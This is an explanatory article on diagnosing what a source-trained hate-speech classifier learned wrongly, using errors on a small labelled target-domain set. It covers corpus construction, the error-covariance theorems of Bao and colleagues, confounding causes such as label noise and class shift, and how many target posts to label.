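# Using a Small Labelled Target-Domain Set to Find What a Source-Trained Classifier Learned Wrongly

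## What a small labelled target set is used for

Hate-speech classifiers learn to sort posts into hateful and non-hateful ones from examples that people have labelled. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) reports that such a classifier labelled "Women are goddesses" and "Genocide is never ok" as hateful, though few people would read either as an attack. The training data may explain the first mistake. If most of the training posts containing the word "women" were attacks on women, the word alone was a good guide to the label, and nothing in training made the classifier use the rest of the sentence. This explanation is a guess from a single error, but anyone with the training posts can check it.

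Mistakes of this kind rarely show up while a classifier works on text like its training data. They appear when it is used on a different kind of text, and somebody has to label some of that text to see them.

### Domains, features and errors

Training adjusts the numbers inside a classifier to make its outputs match the labels on the *training data* as closely as possible. Developers then compare versions of the model on separate *validation data*, keep the best, and score it on *test data* that played no part in building it. Normally all three sets come from one collection, so a good test score is evidence only that the classifier works on text of the same kind.

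The *source domain* is the data distribution the training examples came from, and the *source model* is the classifier trained on them. The *target domain* is the different distribution on which somebody wants to use that classifier. A distribution is, roughly, which texts appear, how often, and with which labels. A difference between the two domains is a *distribution shift*. The target posts may concern other topics, attack other groups, contain more or less hate, or have labels from annotators who followed a different rule.

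A feature is any property of a text that a classifier can use. A *stable feature* has the same relation to the label in all the domains compared; an open threat against an ethnic group is probably one. An *unstable feature* has a relation to the label that changes between domains. For example, the word "women" may be associated with hate in one collection but not in another. Papers often say that a classifier that relies on an unstable feature has learned a *spurious correlation*, although the correlation does hold in the source data.

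With hate as the positive class, "Women are goddesses" is a *false positive*, a harmless text labelled as hate. A *false negative* is a hateful text that the classifier fails to label as hate. To connect either kind of error with a word, researchers compute an *attribution score*, which estimates how much one *token* (a word or piece of a word, the unit the model processes) contributed to one prediction. Integrated gradients, a common method, moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each token along the way. A high score for "women" would suggest that the word contributed to the false positive.

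Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, misleads where one class is much rarer than the other, so most of the work on hate speech reports *macro-F1*. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right; recall is the share of the class's true members that the model finds. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

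and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. Take 1,000 posts of which 268 are hateful, and a useless classifier that labels everything non-hate. Its accuracy is 73.2%. Its F1 is 0.845 for non-hate and zero for hate, which makes a macro-F1 of 0.42, or 42 on the scale of 0 to 100 that many papers use.

### Measuring, adapting, diagnosing

Suppose a platform has a source model and pays people to label a few hundred of its own posts. The obvious use for the labelled posts is to estimate how well the model will do in service, by running it over them and comparing its answers with the labels. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) recommends that platforms adopting a ready-made moderation model validate it this way, on a sample annotated under their own policy, with attention to which kind of error does more harm.

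The platform can also use the posts to adapt the model. It might continue training the model on them or, with less computation, use them to adjust its decision threshold. Many classifiers produce a score and call a text hateful when the score passes a threshold, by default 0.5. Paschalides and colleagues took 200 labelled texts from a dataset and chose the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on them. This raised one small language model's score from .674 to .718 on that dataset's test texts, but the same procedure lowered its score by a point on another dataset. The procedure doesn't require finding out which texts the model misclassified, or why. Some adaptation methods don't need target labels. For example, Sarwar and Murdock (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, propose a method that builds artificial training examples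 from unlabelled target text.

A third use of the same posts is diagnosis, which means finding what the model learned in the source domain that fails in the target. The individual errors matter more here than their number, because two models with the same macro-F1 may fail for unrelated reasons and need different repairs. For example, one may react to any mention of women, while the other may have had no attacks on Muslims in its training data. A labelled sample used this way is a *diagnostic set*, though papers often call it the target validation set. Bose and colleagues state the hypothesis behind this use, which is that errors on a small annotated subset of the target can reveal the spurious correlations that the model learned from the source.

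Bose and colleagues used diagnostic sets of 1,000 to 1,090 texts. These are several times larger than the 200 texts that were enough to move a threshold, but small compared with their training sets of 8,720 to 32,497. They used the same texts to find suspect words, choose settings and select the best model, so one set served for both diagnosis and adaptation. This saves labelling, but the set cannot then fairly measure the finished model, and they took their final scores from separate target test data.

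### Three hate-speech corpora

A random sample of tweets would contain very little hate speech, so researchers building a corpus (a collection of texts for study) search for it. Their search method affects which words appear in the texts labelled as hate. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that classification scores on popular datasets were much lower under realistic conditions that reduce this sampling bias. Experiments like those of Bose and colleagues depend on knowing how each corpus was built, and three English corpora recur in them.

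Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built the corpus that later papers call *Waseem*. Over two months they searched Twitter for terms that had appeared in hateful tweets, among them "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist remarks. They labelled 16,914 tweets, 3,383 of them sexist and 1,972 racist. As intended, the search also returned harmless uses of the same vocabulary. Even so, the ten most frequent words in the sexist tweets include "women", "girls", "female" and "kat", apparently the name of a contestant. The letters "kat" were also among the strongest indicators of sexism in the simple classifier that Waseem and Hovy trained, a clear example of an unstable feature. The corpus is narrow in authorship too, since nine users sent all the racist tweets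 and, according to a finding relayed by Sarwar and Murdock, two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones.

The corpus has also changed since 2016. Its makers released tweet identification numbers instead of texts, so each research team must download the tweets again, and some are no longer available. When Bose and colleagues downloaded them, most of the racist tweets were gone. Of the 10,900 tweets they worked with, 26.8% were hateful, and most of those were sexist. A classifier trained on this version associates words about women with hate, which causes false positives on other corpora. It also associates words about race with non-hate, because they now occur mostly in harmless tweets. One such model classified as non-hateful a text containing the words "I don't hate asians, but I definitely don't like them".

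*SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes the 13,000 English tweets in *HatEval*, a dataset from a public competition. Half are about immigrants and half about women. The organisers collected them by monitoring the accounts of potential victims, downloading the histories of identified haters, and filtering Twitter by keywords, some neutral ("migrant", "refugee") and some derogatory. Only about a tenth of the tweets they annotated were hateful. They raised the share to roughly 42% in the released data to bring the classes nearer to balance, so even the proportion of hate in this corpus results from how it was built.

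Trained annotators wrote the texts in *Dynamic*, the corpus described in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021). Over four rounds they tried to write texts that a classifier would mislabel, and after each round the team retrained it on the new material. From the second round on, half the entries were slight rewrites of existing ones, usually with the label flipped; one harmless rewrite reads "It's wonderful having gay people round here". The corpus has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. Black people and women are the most frequent targets, followed by Jewish people, Muslims and trans people, a much wider range than in the other two corpora. Dynamic is a hard test by design, and perhaps especially hard for a model trained on Waseem, because the first classifier the annotators learned to fool was trained partly on data that Waseem published.

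### The fall in performance between corpora

Bose and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that is small by today's standards, on each corpus in turn. The table gives its average macro-F1 before any attempt at correction.

| Training corpus | Test on Waseem | Test on HatEval | Test on Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 85.4 | 52.6 | 46.7 |
| HatEval | 67.5 | 43.3 | 53.2 |
| Dynamic | 60.3 | 63.3 | 85.1 |

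In the top row, a classifier that does extremely well on Waseem does about as well as a coin toss on HatEval and Dynamic, where random guessing would score about 50 given the share of hate in each. These figures are slightly better than a platform without labelled target data should expect, because the researchers used such data to choose which version of the model to test across corpora.

In the HatEval row, the model surprisingly does far better on Waseem than on HatEval's own test set. To explain the good result, Bose and colleagues point to shared subject matter, since HatEval and what is left of Waseem both contain many tweets against women. A respectable score on a new corpus may thus reflect overlapping topics more than a general ability to recognise hate. The bad result suggests that source and target can differ even within one dataset. Basile and colleagues report that 65% of the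 hateful English tweets about women in HatEval's training set attack a particular individual, compared with 81% in its test set. The competition entry *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* fell from about 81% F1 on the training data to 36% on the official test. Some of that gap may be the usual advantage of scoring a system on data it has already seen, but the gap is very large.

These results date from 2022 or earlier, and small classifiers trained on a single dataset have transferred no better since. In 2026, Paschalides and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It scored .80 to .82 when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. When trained on MHS, a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, it scored only .429 on Dynamic and .273 on HateCheck, a collection of constructed test cases. The only transfer that went well was from Dynamic to HateCheck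 (.845), and both of those datasets consist of texts that people wrote to probe classifiers.

Large language models that receive a written definition of hate do better, though unevenly. In the same study, CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model trained to apply whatever moderation policy it is given, scored .826 on Dynamic and .641 on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored .897 on Dynamic and .682 on MHS. The MHS comments are not too ambiguous to classify, because DistilBERT, a far smaller model, scored at least .80 on them after training on MHS labels. GPT-6 Sol therefore fails to capture something in that dataset's content or labelling, but the scores are not enough to identify it. Paschalides and colleagues point out that the datasets differ in definition, text source and annotators all at once, so a drop cannot be attributed to the definition alone. Outsiders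 also don't know what GPT-6 Sol was trained on, so they can only guess at its source domain.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that larger models transferred better between datasets. But *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that were competitive on general safety benchmarks struggled on a benchmark with a fine-grained list of harms from the games platform Roblox, and some fell below 30% F1. That paper also presents its own Roblox model, so the comparison deserves some caution. It seems that mainly small classifiers trained on one corpus fall to coin-toss level, but that current systems still perform unevenly across datasets. A platform therefore cannot tell from published scores how well a model will do on its own posts.

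Diagnosis begins with labelling some of the target-domain posts. The next step is to run the source model on the labelled posts and identify *candidate causes* of its errors. These can be words, properties that several misclassified posts share, or training examples that may have led the model to learn a wrong pattern. A candidate is unconfirmed until it is tested, for instance by changing the word and checking whether the prediction changes. Correction comes last, because training the model to ignore a wrongly suspected word may remove a useful signal.

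## Why errors on new data can show what a model learned wrongly

Suppose a feature predicts the label well in the source domain but less well in the target. A model trained on the source will weight that feature too heavily for the target, so target examples where the feature points to the wrong label will be overrepresented among its errors. In *Predict then Interpolate*, Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2021) proved a theorem about when this happens and built a training method on it.

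### An example with two features

Their simplest example has a label y and two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The stable feature, x₁, equals the label with probability 0.8 in both domains. The unstable feature, x₂, always equals the label in the source, but only with probability 0.9 in the target. Both labels are equally common, and whether x₁ matches the label is independent of whether x₂ does.

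In the source data, copying x₂ always gives the right answer, while copying x₁ gives the wrong one a fifth of the time. The source model therefore learns to copy x₂ and ignore x₁. The table summarises 1,000 target examples.

| | x₂ equals the label | x₂ differs from the label |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ equals the label | 720 | 80 |
| x₁ differs from the label | 180 | 20 |

The model is right on the 900 examples in the left column and wrong on the 100 in the right column, an error rate of 10%. The correlation between x₂ and the label is +0.8 across the whole target, but it is +1 among the correct predictions, where x₂ always equals the label, and −1 among the errors, where it never does. The stable feature equals the label in 80% of both groups (720 of the 900 correct predictions and 80 of the 100 errors). Someone who didn't know which feature was unstable could find out by comparing the two groups.

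The training method uses the same contrast. If the correct predictions and the errors get equal weight, the +1 and the −1 cancel, leaving x₁ as the only useful feature. In real data nobody knows the right weights, so Bao and colleagues train the final model to do as well as possible under the worst weighting of the groups.

### The proposition and the theorem

Proposition 1 describes how a source model divides the target data. It assumes that the model has learned the true source probabilities, written P_S(y | x₁, x₂). The target distribution P_T is then a mixture of two parts:

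P_T = α × P_right + (1 − α) × P_wrong

P_right(x₁, x₂, y) is proportional to P_T(x₁, x₂, y) × P_S(y | x₁, x₂)

P_wrong(x₁, x₂, y) is proportional to P_T(x₁, x₂, y) × P_S(1 − y | x₁, x₂)

Here α is the average probability the model gives to the true label. An example can belong partly to each group. If the model gives its true label a probability of 0.7, 0.7 of the example counts as right and 0.3 as wrong. In the two-feature example, all the model's probabilities are 0 or 1, so each example belongs wholly to one group and α is 0.9.

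The method compares correct predictions with errors, so it breaks down when α is 0 or 1. When α is 0, every prediction is wrong. This would happen if x₂ always equalled the label in the source and never did in the target, although mixing source and target data directly would still cancel the correlation. When α is 1, there are no errors, which Bao and colleagues take to mean that the model already ignores the unstable feature. However, a model that copied x₂ would also make no errors if x₂ always equalled the label in both domains. By definition, x₂ would then be stable across those two domains, and no target example could show that the model depended on it.

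Theorem 1 concerns the covariance between x₂ and the label, which has the same sign as their correlation. If this covariance is higher in the source than in the target, then it is negative among the source model's errors on the target. The theorem and its proof need all of the following:

- There are two labels, equally common in each domain and among the errors.
- The model has learned the source probabilities exactly, as in Proposition 1.
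- The stable feature x₁ has the same joint distribution with the label in both domains.
- Among examples with the same label, x₁ and x₂ are independent.
- For each value of x₂, the sum P(x₂ | y = 0) + P(x₂ | y = 1) is the same in both domains. With balanced labels, this means that x₂ is equally common overall.
- The unstable feature is binary.

The theorem also covers the opposite case, in which x₂ is more predictive in the target than in the source. The source model then uses x₂ too little, and the covariance among the errors is positive. Errors can therefore reveal a feature that the model underuses as well as one that it overuses.

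Hate-speech data break most of these conditions. Hateful posts are rarely half of the total, and a word such as "women" may be far more common in one corpus than in another. Words also occur together, so a threat and the name of a group are unlikely to be independent even among hateful posts. Bao and colleagues concede that the independence condition may be too restrictive in practice. Their second theorem drops it but only sets an upper limit on the covariance among the errors, and the covariance may still be positive. A reversed correlation among the errors is therefore worth looking for in real text, but it may not appear.

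### What happened on real and altered data

Bao and colleagues first tested the idea on data in which they had planted the unstable feature. They took images of handwritten digits, mislabelled a random quarter of them, and coloured the digits so that colour matched the label for 90% of the images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test data. A model trained normally scored 15.65% on the test because it had learned to rely on colour. Their method scored 71.56%, about as well as a model that was given the colours (70.04%). They also added an artificial word to beer reviews so that it matched the sentiment of the review with similar probabilities. The planted correlation was positive in both training domains and negative among the errors, as the theorem predicts.

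The results on unaltered data are less consistent. One dataset contained medical abstracts about cancer genes, split into two domains by whether they concerned breast cancer. In this dataset, 13 of 15 attributes had opposite correlations among the correct predictions and among the errors. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise hair colour and the domains were women and men. Only 22 of 38 attributes had opposite correlations there. These domains were also larger than most diagnostic sets, with between 1,394 and 94,509 labelled training examples each.

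The size of the difference between the domains also matters. In the beer reviews, the final model did better when the artificial word's reliability differed more between the two training domains. If the word were equally reliable in both, the method would have no difference to use.

### Why the comparison must stay within one label

Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, used the same idea to measure which examples share an unstable feature. Their theorem compares three batches of target examples that all have the same label, two that the source model predicted correctly and one that it got wrong. If the batches are large enough, the average values of the unstable feature in the two correct batches are closer together than the averages in a correct batch and the error batch. The theorem still requires the independence condition,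 along with two others. The label and the unstable feature must each be evenly distributed within the correct group and within the error group, and the unstable feature must be positively correlated with the label in both domains, more strongly in the source domain.

The two-feature example shows why the batches must share a label. Of the 100 errors, 50 have label 1 and x₂ = 0, and the other 50 have label 0 and x₂ = 1. The average of x₂ over all the errors is therefore 0.5. It is also 0.5 over the 900 correct predictions, so a comparison of all errors with all correct predictions finds no difference. Among the examples with label 1, however, the average is 1 for the correct predictions and 0 for the errors. (A reader who looks up Corollary 1 in the appendix will find its inequality signs printed the wrong way round. The proof beneath it gives the direction described here.)

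For a hate-speech classifier, this means comparing false positives with the harmless posts the model got right, and false negatives with the hateful posts it caught. Comparing false positives with all correct predictions would bring in many hateful posts, so the differences would include words that distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones, whether or not the model had misused them.

The 2022 experiments are a fairly direct check that errors carry this information. Bao and colleagues learned a measure of similarity from a model's errors on one kind of beer rating, such as the look of the beer, and used it to group reviews labelled for another, such as the aroma. They then scored how well these groups matched the true ones, defined by the planted word, with 1 being a perfect match. The groups scored between 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.30 to 0.80 for a method that only placed reviews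 with the same label close together. The effect was much weaker on the celebrity photographs, where the share of men differed between the groups by 14 percentage points, but the difference was only 2 points with a rival method that had no second domain.

### A lower error rate does not mean sounder learning

The two-feature example also shows two limits on what errors can establish. The calculations behind these limits use the example's numbers but do not come from Bao and colleagues.

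A model that learned only the stable feature, x₁, errs on 200 of the 1,000 target examples in the table, twice as many as the model that copies x₂. Anyone who chose between the two by target error rate would pick the model that depends on the unstable feature, and for this target that would be the right choice. The features disagree on 260 examples, and x₂ is right on 180 of them. Relying on x₂ does harm only in a domain where x₂ equals the label less than 80% of the time. If that fell to 50%, the model that copies x₂ would err on half of all examples, and the model that uses x₁ would still err on a fifth. Finding that a model relies on an unstable feature therefore doesn't settle whether to remove that feature.

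*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes another such case, in which the unstable features predict the label better than the stable one within any single domain. A simple model relied mostly on the unstable features and scored 97% in training but 57% in a new domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports on coloured digits in three domains. Colour went with the label in two of them, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and the relation was reversed in the third. The standard methods kept a high accuracy in the first two domains and did badly only in the third. A diagnostic set from the 80% domain would have contained few errors, so the model's dependence on colour would have been easy to miss.

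### Errors on source data as a baseline

A reversed correlation among the errors is also weak evidence that a feature's relation to the label has changed. The model that copies the stable feature x₁ is wrong exactly when x₁ differs from the label, so the correlation between x₁ and the label is −1 among its 200 errors. The unstable feature has the same correlation with the label among the other model's errors. Any binary classifier that copies one binary feature will produce this reversal in any domain, however reliable the feature is. If nearly all of a hate classifier's false positives contain the word "women", that suggests the model uses the word, but it doesn't show whether the word's relation to hate has changed.

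The theorem avoids the problem because it divides examples by probability. A model that has correctly learned that x₁ is right 80% of the time gives the true label a probability of 0.8 on 800 of the target examples and 0.2 on the other 200. The error group therefore receives 800 × 0.2 = 160 examples' worth in which x₁ equals the label, and 200 × 0.8 = 160 in which it differs. These cancel, and the correlation is 0. More generally, for a balanced binary feature that equals the label with probability p in the source and q in the target, the correlation among the errors is

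(q − p) / (p + q − 2pq)

when the model uses that feature alone. The result is 0 if the feature is equally reliable in both domains, negative if it is less reliable in the target, and positive if it is more reliable there. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, for instance, it is about −0.38.

This calculation needs a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies in the source, which is a demanding requirement. With yes-or-no predictions, one can instead count the same kind of error in both domains and subtract the source rate from the target rate to get the excess. The model that copies x₁ errs because of x₁ on 20% of the examples in each domain, so there is no excess. The model that copies x₂ errs because of x₂ on none of the source examples and 10% of the target examples, an excess of ten percentage points. The source examples must be held out from training, since a model can memorise the answers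 to examples it was trained on. The comparison is impossible for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) also compares one model under two conditions. The researchers trained models on recordings in which a background sound accompanied the sound to be recognised, then measured recall with and without that background. Since the model was the same both times, they could attribute the difference to the background. Recall fell significantly without the background for four pairs of sounds, including birds with wind and cars with male speech. These were the only pairs for which they concluded that the model had learned to use the background.

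The source-domain baseline is especially important for weak models. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), misclassifications by poor classifiers, such as those for dog breeds, often come from underfitting or from confusion between similar classes. Such a model also makes many errors on source data, and most of its target errors can be explained without reference to the new domain.

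An excess can still mislead if the feature is more common in the target. Suppose 70% of the posts containing "women" are hateful in both domains, and the model labels all of them as hate. If the word occurs in 5% of source posts and 30% of target posts, the resulting false positives rise from 1.5% of all posts to 9%. The word predicts hate equally well in both domains, and false positives rise only because it is more common in the target. The theorem excludes this case by requiring x₂ to be equally common in both domains. Someone with labelled posts from both domains can check for it by comparing the share of posts containing the word that are hateful in each.

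Two domains may be too few to judge a feature in general. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a score for whether a trained model relies on a feature causally or spuriously. The method perturbs the feature and checks whether the average effect on the model's output varies between domains. The score is always zero with fewer than three domains. Comparing one source with one target can show that a feature's relation to the label differs between them, but not which domain is unusual.

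### Other causes of a target error

Even a clear excess of errors on the target may not be caused by an unstable feature. Bao and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their theorem leaves out label noise and distribution shift as sources of mistakes, though their method still worked in experiments that included both. For hate speech, at least four other causes could explain the excess.

A model may fail on new data because of unfamiliar vocabulary, even if it has learned nothing false. If a post's important words rarely appeared in training, the model may misclassify the post because it has learned too little about them. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) makes a similar distinction for images. A model may use the style of its training images together with their content, and do worse when that style is missing, without having associated any particular feature with a class.

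Class frequencies may also change. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) put 13 hate-speech datasets into a common format. In the 12 that contained both classes, the share of hate ranged from 8% to 97%. The share can vary even between versions of the same corpus. Of what they kept from Waseem and Hovy's corpus, 78% was hateful, compared with 26.8% of the copy that Bose and colleagues used.

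Such differences can cause errors by themselves. Suppose a model trained on Dynamic (54.4% hateful) gives a post a 60% chance of being hateful, which is correct for Dynamic. In a domain where only 26.8% of posts are hateful but the language of each class is the same, the correct chance for that post is 32% by Bayes' rule. The model will still label such posts as hateful and will usually be wrong, even though their words are as typical of hateful posts as before. Bao and colleagues found an extreme case in the celebrity photographs. Blond hair was much rarer among the men (2%) than among the women (24%), and the classifier trained on men labelled every woman as dark-haired. Its errors were all the blond women, so they gave no evidence about any other feature.

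A changed labelling rule is harder to recognise. *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) gives examples of similar sentences that have different labels in different datasets. The rule may even vary within a dataset. *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020) reports that words such as "ugly" went with different labels in the training and test sets of the competition that produced HatEval, and attributes its system's failures on tweets about women to a change in annotation. That may be right, but the tweets also changed, which can likewise alter a word's relation to the label. Many more of the hateful tweets about women in the test set attacked a particular individual. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) examined a fall in performance between Waseem and another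 corpus. Incompatible definitions and different data were both possible causes. Labelling the same posts under both definitions would help to separate these causes, but it is slow and difficult. The researchers instead approximated a change of definition by altering how their classifier represented each class, and trained it on different combinations of datasets and definitions.

Finally, some labels are wrong. *Empirical Evaluation of Public HateSpeech Datasets* (2024) lists careless procedures, unskilled annotators and ambiguous language among the reasons. *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2020) sorted a sample of errors by type and found some where the researchers agreed with the model rather than the annotators. In others, the model had reacted to an abusive word regardless of context, including in a post that asked people not to use such words.

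Label noise can produce the same pattern that a diagnostician is looking for. If annotators mislabel 5% of the 1,000 target examples at random, the model that copies x₂ appears to make 140 errors. Only 95 of these are real and the other 45 come from wrong labels, but x₂ differs from the recorded label in all 140. Subtracting the source error rate removes most of the problem if the source labels are equally noisy. The apparent source error rate is then 5%, so the excess on the target is nine points, close to the true figure of ten. If only the target labels are noisy, the excess is 14 points.

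Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to estimate how much different kinds of change contribute. They begin with the inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. To find these, they train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give most weight to those it cannot place with confidence. They then write the rise in error as a sum:

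target error − source error = (E_C[R_S] − E_S[R_S]) + E_C[R_T − R_S] + (E_T[R_T] − E_C[R_T])

R_S and R_T are the model's average error on a given input under the source and target labels. E_S, E_T and E_C are averages over source inputs, target inputs and the inputs common to both. The first bracket is large if inputs that were already hard in the source are more common in the target. The middle term measures the effect of different labels on the same inputs, and the last bracket measures the effect of inputs that were rare or absent in the source. In one of their examples, a model that predicts employment from census data was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Depending on which term is largest, the remedy might be to reweight the West Virginia data, look for additional features, or survey kinds of people missing from the original data. *Who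 experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts with a coarser division into changed inputs and changed outcomes, then searches for the subgroups most harmed by either.

This is of limited help with unstable words, because the result depends on what counts as an input. If the input is only whether a post contains "women", a change in the word's relation to hate belongs in the middle term, together with any change in the labelling rule. If the input is the whole text, harmless posts about women may be new inputs, and errors on them belong in the last term, together with errors caused by unfamiliar vocabulary.

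One of Bose and colleagues' source models labelled the harmless post "Women are goddesses" as hate, an error with several possible explanations. The model may have associated "women" with hate. If the unusual word "goddesses" was missing from the source data, the model had little to go on except "women are", which could begin many insults. If hate was more common in the source than in the target, the model may also have been too likely to label doubtful posts as hateful. The labelling rule could be responsible as well, since some annotators would count a sweeping claim about women as sexist even when it is flattering. Only noise seems unlikely, because few people would dispute that the post is harmless. These explanations lead to different expectations about other posts. For example, if "women" is the cause, the model should also mislabel harmless, otherwise ordinary posts that contain the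 word, and do so more often than on similar source posts.

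## How many target examples to label, and which ones

Testing whether the word "women" causes false positives requires enough harmless target posts containing it to distinguish a systematic error from chance. Even a diagnostic set of several hundred posts may contain very few of these. The set's effective size for this purpose depends on how many errors it contains and how many of those share a cause.

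### Counting errors instead of examples

If a source model errs on 20% of target posts, 100 labelled posts will contain about 20 errors, usually between 12 and 28. False positives and false negatives need separate analyses because each has its own comparison group. If the errors split evenly, each analysis would have about ten.

A classifier's errors are often split unevenly between false positives and false negatives. Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models*, trained a simple baseline on HatEval's English tweets. On 2,971 test tweets, it had a precision of 43% and a recall of 94% for hate, with 1,564 false positives. These figures imply only about 75 false negatives. A random 100 of these tweets would contain about 53 false positives but only two or three false negatives, too few to learn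 anything about the hate the model misses. The three best English entries in the competition had a similar imbalance. Basile and colleagues found 569 test tweets that all three misclassified, and 89% of them were false positives.

When hateful posts are rare, a random sample contains few false negatives. If 10% of a platform's posts are hateful and the model misses 30% of those, false negatives make up 3% of all posts, so finding 30 of them means labelling about 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

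### The chance of meeting a pattern

Suppose that one kind of error occurs in a share p of target posts. A randomly drawn post is something else with probability 1 − p, and n such posts are all something else with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the error at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error found in 1% of posts, this gives 63% with 100 labels and 95% with 300.

A single error is weak evidence of a pattern, and perhaps at least three similar ones are needed to raise suspicion. The chance of finding the error exactly k times in n posts is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts from n. The chance of finding it three or more times is one minus the sum of the chances for k = 0, 1 and 2.

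| Labelled posts | Error in 1% of posts: at least once | Error in 1% of posts: three times or more | Error in 0.5% of posts: at least once | Error in 0.5% of posts: three times or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 8% | 39% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 58% | 78% | 19% |
| 600 | over 99% | 94% | 95% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 88% |

Here p is the share of target posts with the error, not the share with the suspect feature. If harmless posts about women make up 1% of the target and the model mislabels half of them, p is only 0.5%, and the two right-hand columns apply. The table is also optimistic, because whoever reads the three errors may not notice what they have in common.

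The same formula gives a limit on how common an error could be when none of n posts contains it. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call it the *rule of three*. If an error never appears in 100 posts, its rate could still be as high as 3%, and if it never appears in 300, as high as 1%. On a platform with a million posts a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 errors a day.

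### How precisely a small set measures an error rate

Suppose that ten harmless posts in the diagnostic set contain "women" and that the model labels six of them as hate. The observed false-positive rate is 60%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If the model's false-positive rate on similar source posts is 30%, these ten posts don't establish that it does worse on the target.

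If the classifier gets 60 of 100 harmless posts containing "women" wrong, the confidence interval for its error rate on such posts shrinks to about 50% to 70%, which would be narrow enough to settle the question. But if these posts make up 5% of the target data, finding 100 of them by random sampling takes about 2,000 labels.

Medical statisticians study a related problem called external validation, which means testing a prediction model on patients other than those used to develop it. They measure sample size by the number of events, meaning patients who have the outcome the model predicts. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and measured how six published models appeared to perform on them. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200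 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, preferably more than 250 of each, but found that simulations gave more reliable sizes than such rules of thumb. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated drawing 100 samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events in each, from a population in which the model's predicted risks were correct. The curves comparing predicted with observed risk still varied from sample to sample, so anyone with only one of those samples might have wrongly concluded that the model's predictions were inaccurate.

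If each hateful post counts as an event, the validation sets of Bose and colleagues pass these tests. Based on the share of hate in each corpus, they contain roughly 290 to 550 hateful posts each. A set of 200 posts with the same share of hate as the Waseem corpus would contain only about 54. On a platform where a tenth of posts are hateful, finding 100 events would require labelling about 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

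These minimum sizes are for measuring a model's overall performance, and diagnosing its errors requires more examples. A set with 100 hateful posts, of which the model misses 20, gives a usable estimate of recall but only 20 false negatives to divide among several possible causes.

### Which posts to label

Random sampling gives every target post the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the target's. But at a 20% error rate, about four in five labels go to posts the model already classifies correctly. Some of these posts are needed for comparison with the errors, but probably not that many.

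One alternative is *uncertainty sampling*, which means labelling the posts the model is least sure about. If the model's probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong on about half the posts it gives a 50% chance of being hateful. The method comes from active learning, which aims to improve a model with as few new labels as possible.

Uncertainty sampling is less suited to diagnosis, because unstable features often produce confident mistakes. *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* gives an example from HatEval. A classifier gave the tweet "this needs to go viral please rt #buildthatwall" an 86% probability of being hateful, but its label was non-hate. In the training data, 98% of the tweets that mentioned this hashtag or its variant #BuildTheWall were hateful, so the data supported a confident prediction. Uncertainty sampling would select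 many other tweets before this one.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) proposed an early algorithm for finding such mistakes. They call an error made with low confidence a *known unknown* and one made with high confidence an *unknown unknown*. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour alone separates the two training classes, the classifier may confidently label a white dog as a cat.

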